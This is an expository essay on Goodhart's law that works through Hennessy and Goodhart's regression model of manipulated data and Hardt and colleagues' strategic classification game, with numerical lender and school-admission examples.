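# Goodhart's law in two models: Hennessy and Goodhart's structural regression and Stackelberg strategic classification

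## Goodhart's law and the game between an evaluator and those it scores

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control or reward behaviour. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England in the 1970s. People now apply it outside monetary policy, to exam results, credit scores and the scores that engineers use to train AI systems. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is harder to observe. For example, a lender cannot see whether an applicant will repay, so it looks at the applicant's bank balance. Once applicants learn that the balance decides who gets a loan, they have a reason to change it, and it may stop tracking repayment.

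Two papers model this problem mathematically. In both, the evaluator is whoever sets the rule, and an agent is whoever faces the rule and can respond to it. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), whose second author is the Goodhart the law is named after, models an evaluator who predicts a quantity by regression. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, 2016) models an evaluator who accepts or rejects each agent. Which model better describes real measures depends on a few assumptions, which can be introduced with the example of a lender who has one number per applicant.

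### The 1975 remark and the Lucas critique

The law began as an aside about the money supply. In 1970 Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett estimated how much money people and firms in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship looked quite stable, both for M1, a narrow measure of money, and for £M3, a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. A later Bank of England paper, quoted by Hacche (1974) in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, judged such equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". The Bank concluded that if the demand for money was predictable and fell as interest rates rose, the authorities could control the money supply through interest rates and give up the direct credit controls they had kept on the main banks almost continuously since 1939.

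The British authorities gave up ceilings on bank lending in 1971, and within a couple of years the equation for £M3, a measure of broad money, had failed. £M3 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied. Banks bid for deposits so aggressively that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. M1, which was not the Bank of England's main measure, continued to follow its earlier pattern. Goodhart noticed that in other developed countries, too, the measure that broke down most clearly was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

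At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, Goodhart stated that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appears to be a 1997 rewording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*.

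Goodhart calls the remark a jocular footnote. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account that appears to be his, acknowledges that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Critics instead attributed the 1972–73 episode to monetary policy that was too loose. The episode also differs from the lender's problem because, in Goodhart's account, the banks were not trying to game the equation. It stopped working as a side effect of their competition for business under new rules.

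A year later Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, supplied the analysis that the remark lacked. He criticized the practice of estimating equations for the economy on past data and then feeding in different policies to compare the results. Such an equation gives the next period's state of the economy as F(y, x, θ, ε), where y is the current state, x includes policy, ε is chance and θ is the set of numbers that the econometrician estimates. The comparison is valid only if θ stays the same when policy changes. But θ summarizes decisions that households and firms made based on their expectations about the future. If the government changes its policy systematically, they will decide differently, and θ will change. Lucas granted that the models forecast well over short horizons, but denied that this was any evidence about what a different policy would do. Economists call this argument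 the Lucas critique. *Goodhart's law* treats the law as somewhat broader, since authorities who have announced a target also have an incentive to ignore others' manipulation of it so that they can claim success.

Economists respond to the Lucas critique with structural models. Hennessy and Goodhart, borrowing a phrase from Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, describe such a model as "explicit about preferences, technology, and information sets". The modeller specifies what agents want, what they give up by taking each action and what they know, then computes how they would behave under a new rule instead of assuming they would behave as they did under the old one.

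### A lender with one number per applicant

Suppose a lender wants to know y, the number of pounds a month an applicant can repay. The lender sees only x, the balance in the applicant's account on the day of the application, in hundreds of pounds. The balance is the feature, the observed characteristic that enters the rule. In records from years when applicants didn't know the balance mattered, y = 20 + 4x on average. An applicant with £1,000 in the account (x = 10) can therefore repay about £60 a month.

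Applicants can improve by saving, which raises their balance and makes them better able to repay. They can also manipulate their balance by borrowing from a brother for a week, which raises it without changing their ability to repay. Hennessy and Goodhart allow their agents only to manipulate.

The lender needs a rule for turning account balances into loans. Under a score rule, the reward rises continuously with the predicted value, so an applicant with a higher predicted repayment gets a larger loan. Under a cutoff rule, every applicant above a threshold gets the same reward, so an applicant with £1,000 in the account might get the standard loan while one with £990 gets nothing.

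An applicant's best response is the action that leaves the applicant best off given the rule. We assume that each extra pound of predicted repayment is worth one point to the applicant, and that padding the balance by £100a takes away a²/2 points, so each further hundred pounds is harder to borrow than the last. Under the score rule the applicant gains 4a points and loses a²/2. The difference is largest at a = 4, because up to there a little more padding adds more points than it takes away, and beyond there it takes away more than it adds. Every applicant therefore adds £400, whatever the true balance.

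The same costs produce a different pattern under the cutoff rule. Suppose the standard loan is worth 8 points. Padding a balance by £400 costs 8 points, so applicants with true balances between £600 and £1,000 pad them to exactly £1,000. Those below £600 don't pad, because reaching the cutoff would cost more than the loan is worth, and those at £1,000 or above already qualify.

A lender that extrapolated from the old records would apply 20 + 4x to the padded balances and overestimate every applicant by £16 a month. A lender with a structural model can compute the £400 before seeing any padded applications, but only if it knows the costs. Hennessy and Goodhart assume that their statistician knows them and that the historical data contain no manipulation.

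### Both evaluators move first

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a move and the other then responds. Here, the lender publishes its rule, and the applicants read it and decide how much to pad. A lender who anticipates this chooses the rule with their response in mind. Under the score rule, it can publish 4 + 4x instead of 20 + 4x, and the predictions are correct again. Under the cutoff rule, it can move the cutoff to £1,400, which only applicants with a true £1,000 or more will find worth reaching.

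Both papers analyse a Stackelberg game. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the statistician posts a prediction model before the agents act, and they call this role the "Stackelberg leader". In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt and colleagues call the evaluator the Jury, and it also publishes its rule first.

The two models differ in the reward, the costs, the variety among agents and the evaluator's objective. Hennessy and Goodhart's agents gain from every increase in the predicted value, while agents in a cutoff game gain only by getting over the line. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, costs rise ever more steeply with the size of the manipulation, measured either in absolute terms or relative to the true feature. According to Hennessy and Goodhart, Hardt and colleagues consider only costs of the form max(0, g(x′) − f(x)) for a move from x to x′. Hennessy and Goodhart's main results assume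 that all agents share a cost function, so in the lender's case everybody responds to the score rule in the same way. Under a cutoff, agents with the same cost function can respond differently because they start at different distances from the line. The statistician tries to predict amounts accurately, whereas the Jury tries to get as many yes-or-no decisions right as possible.

Instead of planning ahead, a lender could re-estimate its equation every year on the latest applicants. If the equation stops changing, it has reached a Nash fixed point, a rule that best fits the data agents produce in response to it. In the example so far, refitting gives the same equation as planning ahead. The first refit turns 20 + 4x into 4 + 4x. The slope is still 4, so applicants still add £400, and the next refit gives 4 + 4x again.

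The two approaches give different results when applicants differ in their ability to pad their balances. Suppose half of them have a helpful brother and face the costs above, while the other half cannot pad at all. Having a brother is unrelated to the true balance, and true balances have a standard deviation of about £260.

| The lender's approach | Slope | Mean squared error that padding adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
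| Keep the old slope, correct the intercept | 4 | 64 |
| Refit every year until the rule settles | 3 | 27 |
| Commit to the best rule in advance | about 2.64 | about 24.6 |

If the lender refits the rule every year, the slope goes from 4 down to about 2.5, up to 3.2 and so on, until it settles at 3. A lender who commits to a flatter rule does slightly better, but that rule is hard to stick to because, at the end of the year, a slope of about 3.2 would fit the applications better. If the lender then published the steeper slope, applicants would pad more the following year. Hennessy and Goodhart credit Frankel and Kartik (2022) with the general point that, when agents differ in this way, the evaluator should commit beforehand to a rule that will look inefficient afterwards.

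### Inflation and information loss

When every applicant adds £400, all the predictions rise by £16 and the ranking stays the same, so an applicant with a true £900 still ranks above one with a true £800. A lender who knows the size of this inflation can correct it by subtracting £16 from each prediction. Hennessy and Goodhart prove more generally that when the cost of manipulation depends on its absolute size, the evaluator can keep the slopes from the old data and only has to lower the intercept. They call the excess in the uncorrected predictions Goodhart bias.

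The hard part is knowing how large the effect will be. In late 1973 the Bank of England introduced the "corset", a limit on the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits. By the time it reimposed the limit in 1976, the banks had become better at routing business around it. When the corset was about to be permanently removed in the summer of 1980, Goodhart and his colleagues knew that the diverted business would flow back and increase £M3, by then the government's official target. Goodhart recalls that they forecast a rise of somewhat over 2% for June. It actually rose by nearly 5%, which made the target meaningless.

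If only some applicants have a brother, the ranking becomes less accurate. With a slope of 4, an applicant with a true balance of £800 and a brother shows £1,200 and ranks above an applicant with a true balance of £1,000 and no brother. Lowering the intercept subtracts the same amount from both scores, so they stay in the wrong order, and no cutoff can admit the better applicant without also admitting the worse one. This is information loss, since the balance is now a poorer guide to who can repay. A flatter slope limits the loss, but only because the lender then relies less on the balance.

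The pile-up at a cutoff is harder to classify. Applicants with true balances anywhere from £600 to £1,000 all show exactly £1,000, so the lender can no longer tell them apart and loses information it would need to set the size of each loan. But if all applicants face the same costs, the lender can still get every acceptance and rejection right by moving the cutoff to £1,400.

Proxies also fail when nobody manipulates them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and only the adversarial one requires an agent with goals of its own. In the regressional case, a lender who picks the applicants with the highest balances will pick some who happened to apply on payday, and they will repay less than predicted even if they have never heard of the rule. In the extremal case, the relationship between balance and repayment that holds for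 ordinary balances may not hold for very large ones. In the causal case, the evaluator's own intervention can break the link between proxy and goal. For example, a lender could raise applicants' balances by paying money into their accounts, but their repayments would not rise as it expected. The agents in Hennessy and Goodhart's model and in that of Hardt and colleagues are all adversarial, so lower repayments than predicted support neither model until someone has checked that applicants were padding their balances.

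## Hennessy and Goodhart's model of prediction from manipulated data

Goodhart's 1975 remark gave no way to calculate how badly a statistical relationship would break down. Hennessy and Goodhart argue that an evaluator who knows the cost of manipulation can calculate the damage in advance and undo it. In their model, the evaluator publishes its whole rule and every agent manipulates its data, but the predictions are exactly the same as if nobody had. The evaluator doesn't need to detect manipulation or give agents a reason to be honest.

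*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes two of the usual defences against manipulation, both cruder than Hennessy and Goodhart's. Some evaluators use only features that they think agents cannot change, which amounts to assuming that the cost of manipulation is infinite for the features they keep and zero for the ones they drop. Others keep the rule secret and re-estimate it from time to time, which leaves them exposed if agents work out the rule or the law requires evaluators to disclose it. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the evaluator can use every useful feature and disclose the rule.

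### Two cohorts and three conditions

The model has two cohorts of agents. The historical cohort lived before the rule existed and had no reason to manipulate, so the evaluator sees their true features and their outcomes. The future cohort will face the rule, and the evaluator has to predict their outcomes using only the features they choose to show.

In both cohorts the outcome is the same weighted sum of the true features, plus normally distributed noise. An agent whose true feature is x shows x + a, where a is the manipulation and does not affect the outcome. Each feature has its own manipulation cost, which is the same for all agents and known to the evaluator. The agents know the rule. This assumption suits regulated lending, where lenders must be able to explain how each variable affects a score, as Gamba and Hennessy (2024) note in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk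 Prediction*.

The evaluator fits an intercept b₀ and slopes b₁, b₂ and so on to the historical data. It then publishes a rule with intercept p₀ and slopes p₁, p₂ and so on, which may be different. Hennessy and Goodhart call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium if it meets three conditions:

- Each agent chooses the manipulation that maximizes the agent's prediction minus the cost of manipulating.
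- The published rule is manipulation-proof. For every possible agent, it gives the same prediction on the manipulated features as the clean model gives on the true ones: p₀ + Σpⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) = b₀ + Σbⱼxⱼ.
- The clean model fits the historical data as well as possible, in the sense that its coefficients minimize the squared errors plus a penalty on large slopes.

"Manipulation-proof" is a slightly misleading name, because the agents still manipulate. It means only that their manipulation doesn't affect the predictions. The standard is also relative, because the published rule has to match the clean model, including its errors.

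### Ridge and Lasso

The penalty in the last condition comes from ordinary statistical practice, not from manipulation. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual outcomes. Suppose a lender has 30 facts about each of 40 past applicants. With so many coefficients to adjust, least squares will overfit, meaning that it will fit coincidences among those 40 people that won't recur among the next 40.

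Ridge and Lasso regression reduce overfitting by penalizing large slopes. Ridge minimizes the sum of the squared errors plus λ(b₁² + b₂² + …), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, uses the penalty λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + …) instead. Both methods produce slopes that are systematically a little too small but vary less from sample to sample. Statisticians normally leave the intercept out of the penalty and rescale the features to a common variance first, according to *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), a review of these methods.

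For example, take two uncorrelated features, each measured from its average and each with squares that sum to 100 over the sample. Suppose least squares gives slopes of 2 and 0.3. Ridge with λ = 25 multiplies both by 100/125, which gives 1.6 and 0.24. Lasso with λ = 80 subtracts 0.4 from each, stopping at zero, which gives 1.6 and 0. Lasso drops weak features that ridge would keep with smaller slopes.

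Ridge and Lasso can equivalently be written with a limit t on the size of the coefficients instead of a penalty. Ridge minimizes the squared errors subject to b₁² + b₂² + … ≤ t, and Lasso minimizes them subject to |b₁| + |b₂| + … ≤ t. Each penalty λ corresponds to some limit t, and a larger λ means a smaller t. Hennessy and Goodhart need this version because, for certain manipulation costs, the limited quantity measures Goodhart bias.

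### When the cost depends on the size of the change

Hennessy and Goodhart begin with a cost of (c/γ)|a|^γ for a manipulation a, where c > 0 and γ > 1. The parameter c scales the cost, and γ sets how steeply it rises as the manipulation grows. The cost is quadratic when γ = 2.

If the published slope p is positive, a little more manipulation raises the prediction at a rate of p and raises the cost at a rate of c·a^(γ−1). The agent stops where these are equal:

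a = (p/c)^(1/(γ−1))

If the slope is negative, the agent lowers the feature by the distance the same formula gives with |p| in place of p. The formula doesn't include the true feature x, so every agent moves the feature equally far. Agents move a feature further when its slope is steeper.

Now suppose a naive evaluator publishes the clean coefficients unchanged. Each feature then adds its slope times its manipulation to every agent's prediction, and the total is the Goodhart bias:

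bias = Σ (1/cⱼ)^(1/(γ−1)) · |bⱼ|^(γ/(γ−1))

The bias is upward even for features with negative slopes, because agents push each feature in whichever direction raises their prediction. Each agent's manipulation cost is 1/γ times the bias. These two results make up Lemma 1 of the paper.

With quadratic costs and the same c for every feature, the bias simplifies to (b₁² + b₂² + …)/c. Ridge regression limits the numerator, so a binding budget of t gives a bias of t/c, which falls in proportion to t. Shrinking a slope reduces the bias in two ways, since agents move the feature less and each unit of movement changes the prediction less. In the example above, with c = 4, the least-squares slopes produce a bias of 1.02 and the Ridge slopes a bias of 0.65.

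Lasso appears at the other extreme, when γ is very large. Set c = 1, so that the cost is |a|^γ/γ. For large γ, this is close to zero when |a| is below one and very large when |a| is above one, so agents can move a feature by up to one unit at almost no cost but can hardly move it any further. With a slope of 2, an agent moves the feature by 2 units if γ = 2, by 1.07 if γ = 11 and by 1.007 if γ = 101. With a slope of 0.3, the distances are 0.3, 0.89 and 0.99. In the limit, agents move every feature that has a nonzero slope by one unit, so each feature adds the absolute value of its slope to the prediction. The bias is then |b₁| + |b₂| + …, the quantity that Lasso limits. These results for Ridge and Lasso are Proposition 1.

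The Lasso result is more fragile than the Ridge result because it depends on the units of each feature. If a lender records balances in pounds instead of hundreds of pounds, the formula sets the limit on manipulation at £1 instead of £100. The match with Lasso is meaningful only if agents face a hard limit on manipulating each feature and the evaluator has scaled each feature so that its limit is one. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, points out that Lasso is also sensitive to units when nobody manipulates.

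In the London Business School version of their abstract, Hennessy and Goodhart say that quadratic costs "micro-found" Ridge, meaning that Ridge follows from how agents behave. The claim has some merit. If an evaluator publishes its Ridge coefficients unchanged, the bias adds roughly (t/c)² to its average squared error, so the evaluator has a reason to choose a smaller budget than overfitting alone would justify. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) prove a more precise version in *Strategic Feature Selection*. When costs are quadratic and all features are equally costly to manipulate, the right amount of Ridge produces the most accurate linear rule available to an evaluator who cannot adjust its intercept for manipulation.

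Real evaluators restrict their slopes for this reason. The US government pays private Medicare insurers according to a regression on patients' diagnoses, and insurers respond by reporting more diagnoses and more severe ones. Kaur and colleagues report that the agency in charge dropped two conditions from the formula for 2024 and forced related diabetes diagnoses to carry the same weight. But a penalty that doesn't depend on how easily each feature can be manipulated can remove the wrong one. Björkegren and colleagues simulate a case in which the more predictive of two features is much easier to manipulate. As the penalty rises, Lasso first drops the feature that is harder to manipulate.

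### Why lowering the intercept is enough

An evaluator who can change the intercept does not need to shrink slopes to deal with manipulation. Proposition 2 generalizes the lender's correction, which keeps the clean slopes and subtracts the bias from the intercept.

Lowering the intercept works as a correction because the intercept doesn't affect how much anyone manipulates. Agents get it whatever features they show, so lowering it takes the same amount from manipulators and honest agents and leaves the gain from manipulating unchanged. The slopes are also unchanged, so agents behave exactly as the evaluator assumed when calculating the correction.

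Suppose the clean model is 10 + 2x, with c = 4 and γ = 2. Each agent raises the feature by 2/4 = 0.5, which adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the prediction and costs (4/2) × 0.5² = 0.5. An agent with a true feature of 3 should get a prediction of 16, but shows 3.5 and gets 17. The evaluator publishes 9 + 2x instead, and the agent gets 16.

The agent is now 0.5 worse off than if nobody manipulated, but still has no reason to stop, because showing the true 3 would save 0.5 in costs but result in a prediction of 15. Gamba and Hennessy compare a similar equilibrium in their model to one Stein described in 1989, in which managers secretly borrow to inflate their firms' earnings, but investors expect this and price the shares correctly. Hennessy and Goodhart call this kind of manipulation wasteful and futile, and show that a planner who counted its cost would choose a heavier penalty than the evaluator does.

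No rule could do better than this correction, at least when costs are quadratic and there is enough clean data to determine the true slopes. Kaur and colleagues show that using the clean slopes with the lowered intercept reduces the average squared error to the noise that would remain if the evaluator could see everyone's true features. They also show that some error beyond this noise remains if the evaluator misjudges the costs.

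### When the cost depends on the proportion

A company that wants to overstate its sales by £1 million will find this easier if its true sales are £200 million than if they are £2 million. For cases like financial statements, Hennessy and Goodhart suggest that the cost should depend on the manipulation as a proportion of the true feature. They assume that true features are positive and use a cost of (c/γ)|a/x|^γ·x. Setting the marginal cost equal to the slope now gives

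a = (p/c)^(1/(γ−1)) · x

so everyone inflates the feature by the same percentage, and agents with larger true features add more.

With the same numbers as before, the clean model is 10 + 2x, c = 4 and γ = 2. If the evaluator publishes the clean model, every agent inflates the feature by half its true value. An agent with a true value of 3 shows 4.5 and gets a prediction of 19 instead of 16, while an agent with a true value of 5 shows 7.5 and gets 25 instead of 20. The bias is 3 for the first agent and 5 for the second, so changing the intercept can't remove it for both, and the evaluator has to lower the slope.

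It can't simply divide the slope by 1.5, because agents would inflate less in response to a lower slope and the correction would be too large. The evaluator needs a slope that is right given the inflation that the slope itself causes. A published slope of p leads agents to show x(1 + p/4), which contributes p(1 + p/4)x to the prediction. For this to equal 2x, p has to satisfy

p + p²/4 = 2

which gives p = √12 − 2, or about 1.46. Agents then inflate the feature by about 37%, and the intercept stays at 10. Proposition 4 gives the general equation, b = p + (1/c)^(1/(γ−1))·|p|^(γ/(γ−1)), which the evaluator solves separately for each feature.

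| True feature | Clean prediction | Shown under absolute costs | Prediction from 9 + 2x | Shown under relative costs | Prediction from 10 + 1.46x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 16 | 3.5 | 16 | 4.10 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 5.5 | 20 | 6.83 | 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 10.5 | 30 | 13.66 | 30 |

An evaluator that refits the rule each year would reach the same rule more slowly. After publishing a slope of 2, it would estimate 1.33 from the inflated data, then 1.5, then 1.45, and so on towards 1.46. With these costs, the manipulation-proof rule is also a Nash fixed point.

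The quadratic equation has a second solution, a slope of about −5.46. With that slope, agents would push the feature so far down that it became negative, and the minus signs of the slope and the feature would cancel. Negative values make no sense for a feature such as a firm's sales.

### When no slope can correct the bias

Hennessy and Goodhart mention that the equation for relative costs may have no real solution, which happens when a feature counts against the agent strongly enough. Suppose x is an applicant's other debts in thousands of pounds, and the clean slope is −2, so each £1,000 of debt lowers the prediction by 2. Applicants then gain by hiding debt. With quadratic costs and c = 4, they hide a quarter of their debt if the published slope is −1, half if it is −2, and all of it if it is −4.

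| Published slope | Share of debt hidden | Effect on the prediction per £1,000 of true debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 25% | −0.75 |
| −2 | 50% | −1 |
| −3 | 75% | −0.75 |
| −4 | 100% | 0 |

A steeper slope deducts more for each pound of visible debt but leaves less debt visible, much as a higher tax rate can shrink the tax base. The lender needs an effect of −2, but the strongest it can achieve is −1. In general, the effect is strongest at a published slope of −c/2, where it equals −c/4, so no manipulation-proof rule exists if the clean slope is below −c/4.

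A clean slope between −c/4 and zero has two solutions. If the clean slope is −0.75, the lender can publish either −1 or −3 and get the same predictions, though −3 makes applicants spend far more on hiding their debts. Hennessy and Goodhart state that slopes "shift downward" under relative costs, which makes positive slopes flatter, as when 2 becomes 1.46, and negative slopes steeper, as when −0.75 becomes −1.

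If the lender with a clean slope of −2 publishes that slope, all applicants show exactly half their debts. The lender could then work out everyone's true debts by doubling, but it cannot use that knowledge in its rule. Refitting to the new data would give a slope of −4, and once the lender published that, all applicants would hide all their debts and the feature would be useless. This is a collapse in Goodhart's original sense, and it happens even though all applicants share one cost function that the lender could have known. With a linear rule on this feature, the lender does best to commit to −2 and accept that debt will count for half as much as it should.

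### Imputing manipulation to the training data

The two corrections come from algebra that works for two families of cost functions. For other cases Hennessy and Goodhart propose an algorithm:

1. Choose candidate coefficients.
2. For each person in the historical data, calculate how that person would have manipulated if faced with those coefficients, and replace the true features with the manipulated ones.
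3. Measure how well the candidate coefficients predict the known outcomes from the altered features, and add the penalty. Repeat with other candidates and keep the best.

With the absolute costs above, a candidate slope of 2 adds 0.5 to every historical x, so the rule 10 + 2x predicts 1 too much on average. The algorithm therefore chooses 9 + 2x, which is right on average. With the relative costs, a candidate slope of 2 inflates every x by half and so acts like a slope of 3. A slope of 1.5 acts like 2.06, and a slope of 1.46 acts like 2, the slope that fits the outcomes. When no slope gives the clean predictions, as with the hidden debts, the algorithm still returns the closest fit it can find.

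The algorithm reproduces the relative-cost correction only if there is no penalty or if the penalty applies to the effective slope after manipulation. Hennessy and Goodhart apply it to the published slope instead. For a single feature with a least-squares slope of 2, the Ridge penalty from the earlier example and c = 4, solving the clean regression first and then correcting it gives a published slope of 1.22, whereas the algorithm as they write it gives about 1.35. The published slope is smaller than the effective slope, so the same λ penalizes it less. With absolute costs, the two methods agree because manipulation doesn't change the slopes.

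Björkegren and colleagues had already used the same idea for quadratic costs that depend on the absolute change. Their estimator minimizes squared errors on features that include the manipulation the coefficients would cause, and it allows for some agents being better at manipulating than others. Hennessy and Goodhart add the formulas for the corrections, the relative-cost case and the link to Ridge and Lasso. They check the algorithm on the two cost functions they had already solved, and describe this as an informal test.

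### Why clean data cannot reveal the bias

Evaluators usually choose λ by cross-validation. They set aside part of the historical data, fit the model to the rest, test its predictions on the part they set aside, and repeat with different parts and different values of λ. This method detects overfitting well because coincidences in one part of the data don't recur in another.

Cross-validation cannot detect Goodhart bias, because the people in the held-out data also belong to the historical cohort and didn't manipulate. Any test on historical data will even favour the wrong rule. On that data 10 + 2x is right on average and 9 + 2x is too low by 1, but 10 + 2x will be too high by 1 for everyone who faces it.

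In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, ordinary least squares had an average squared error of 0.27 on clean data, compared with 9.2 for their own method. Once agents responded to the rules, the error was 3,961 for least squares and 1.9 for their method. A lender who tested both rules on old records would therefore have picked least squares. Björkegren and colleagues chose the example to show how standard methods can fail, and some of their simulated agents were ten times better at manipulating than others, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about typical cases.

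An evaluator who knows the manipulation costs can solve this by imputing manipulation to both the training and test data. Otherwise, the evaluator will find out only when the future cohort's outcomes arrive, which may take years for a loan.

### A shift in the numbers but not in the ranking

In the lender's example, equal padding left the ranking of applicants unchanged. When all agents change a feature by the same percentage, their order on it and its correlation with the outcome also stay the same. If an evaluator re-estimated the equation after publishing the manipulation-proof rule, the intercept would be lower under absolute costs, or the slopes would be lower under relative costs, but the equation would explain as much of the variation in outcomes as before. The model therefore predicts that, wherever a manipulation-proof rule exists, manipulation inflates or rescales features without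 losing information.

This also holds outside linear regression. Gamba and Hennessy study a lender who estimates the probability that a borrower will repay, using the logit and probit models that are standard in credit scoring. In one version, each borrower decides whether to raise a feature by a fixed amount, at a cost that varies randomly across borrowers. If the feature is predictive enough, there is an equilibrium in which every borrower raises it, and lowering the intercept restores the predictive power the lender would have had without manipulation. Gamba and Hennessy find that the lender can even benefit from publishing a slope steeper than the true one, so that borrowers who would have stayed honest manipulate as well.

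## Strategic classification as a game over a cutoff

A lender's model may estimate how much an applicant will repay, but the lender often just approves or refuses the loan. Universities likewise admit or reject applicants, and spam filters deliver or block messages. For these decisions, the evaluator only needs to put each case on the right side of a cutoff, not recover its true score as Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician does. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt and colleagues show that this can be a much easier problem. For a broad family of manipulation costs, an evaluator can use ordinary labelled examples to find a rule that is nearly as accurate as any rule could be once agents respond to it. This holds even if the true outcome has no simple relationship to the features, such as a weighted sum.

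The approach has roots in spam filtering. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models an email provider that commits to a filter and senders who then rewrite their messages, with a penalty that grows with the square of the change. Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 emails at a time and tested them on later emails from four collections. Their best filter did significantly better than a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It had only a slight advantage, 16 to 14, over a filter designed for senders who move at the same time as the provider. In this version of the model, senders gain from every reduction in a message's spam score, so they face something closer to a score rule than a cutoff.

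### The Jury and the Contestant

Hardt and colleagues make the reward all or nothing. In their example, a school knows that pupils from homes with many books tend to do well. If it admits pupils based on the number of books at home, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

The Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) for every possible set of features. The Contestant, who stands for all the applicants, sees the classifier and decides what to show. An applicant with true features x shows Δ(x) and pays c(x, Δ(x)) for the change. If h(x) is the applicant's true label, the payoffs are:

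- for the Jury, the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)
- for the Contestant, the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

The true label depends on the features the applicant started with. In this model, buying books never makes an applicant a better student, so every change to the features is manipulation.

Acceptance raises an applicant's payoff from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. Applicants who are already accepted don't change their features. A rejected applicant finds the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted and makes it if it costs less than 2. The number 2 only sets the units, so a cost of 1 is half the gain from acceptance.

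Hardt and colleagues call the highest accuracy the Jury can achieve against these responses the strategic maximum. It can be below 100% even if the Jury knows everyone's true label.

### A cutoff on a scale from 0 to 10

Suppose applicants have a single feature, with values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those at 6 or above are qualified. Being accepted adds 2 to an applicant's utility. Raising the feature subtracts 1 per unit, and lowering it subtracts nothing. Applicants will therefore raise it by up to 2 units if that gets them accepted.

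If the Jury posts the true cutoff of 6, everyone from 4 up gets in. The applicants between 4 and 6 are unqualified and make up a fifth of the total, so the error rate is 20%. If the Jury posts a cutoff of 8 instead, it classifies everyone correctly, because only applicants from 6 up find that cutoff worth reaching.

| Posted cutoff | Who manipulates | Who gets in | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
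| 6 | 4 to 6 | 4 and above | 20% |
| 7 | 5 to 7 | 5 and above | 10% |
| 8 | 6 to 8 | 6 and above | 0% |
| 9 | 7 to 9 | 7 and above | 10% |

Applicants between 6 and 8, half of all qualified applicants, now have to make an effort to get a place that they would have got without it if nobody manipulated. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, call this extra effort by qualified people the "cost of strategy".

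The correction also requires a scale that extends high enough. If acceptance were worth 5 instead of 2, the right cutoff would be 11, but the Jury could set it no higher than 10. That cutoff would still admit everyone from 5 up, so the strategic maximum would be 90%.

A Jury that refits its cutoff every year, instead of planning ahead, may never reach 8. Suppose it starts at 6 and later learns who was qualified. It finds a crowd of unqualified applicants at exactly 6 and raises the cutoff just enough to reject them. The next year's applicants move up to the new cutoff, and the Jury raises it again. The cutoff stops rising at 7, where everyone from 5 to 7 shows exactly 7. Half of them are qualified, so rejecting them all would cause as many errors as it prevented, and the Jury stays at 7 with a 10% error rate. Every cutoff from 7 to 8 is a Nash fixed point, but only 8 is perfectly accurate.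 In Hennessy and Goodhart's model with shared, absolute costs, by contrast, refitting leads to the same rule as planning ahead.

The fixed points are also fragile. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove that they disappear if a random fraction of applicants, however small, never manipulates, and that refitting then moves the cutoff up and down forever.

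### Why one threshold is enough

A cutoff is the obvious kind of rule when there is one feature. Hardt and colleagues prove that if costs are separable, the Jury needs to consider only cutoffs on a single number, even when it has 15 features and a vast number of rules to choose from.

In the simplest separable case, every set of features has a price tag g, and moving from x to y costs the difference between the two price tags:

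c(x, y) = max(0, g(y) − g(x))

A household that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for the 50 it adds, and getting rid of books is free. Hardt and colleagues also allow separate functions for the starting point and the destination, as long as everyone has a free option, and the same argument applies.

Suppose a book costs 0.01 and a certificate from a weekend course costs 0.5. The school admits pupils who have 500 books, or 300 books and two certificates.

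1. A rejected family looks for the cheapest way in. The price tag is 5 for 500 books, and 4 for 300 books and two certificates. Whatever the family already owns reduces both bills by the same amount, so the cheapest way in is the same for every family.
2. A family has to pay 4 minus its own price tag, so it gets in if its price tag is above 2. A family with 250 books has a price tag of 2.5, pays 1.5 and gets in. A family with 100 books and one certificate has a price tag of 1.5 and would have to pay 2.5, so it stays out.
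3. The school can now replace its rule with a simpler one that admits any family with a price tag of at least 4. The cheapest way in still has a price tag of 4, so exactly the same families get in.

The school can replace any other rule, however elaborate, in the same way. If s is the lowest price tag that a rule accepts, everyone with g(x) > s − 2 ends up accepted, and nothing else about the rule affects who gets in. The school therefore only needs to search for the best s instead of searching over all possible classifiers.

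This also shows how much the Jury can lose to manipulation. No rule can separate two families with the same price tag, even if one has read the 200 books it owns and the other owns four certificates. If price tags are unrelated to who will succeed, the school can do no better than to accept everyone or reject everyone. The strategic maximum may therefore be low, and a rule that comes close to it may still be inaccurate.

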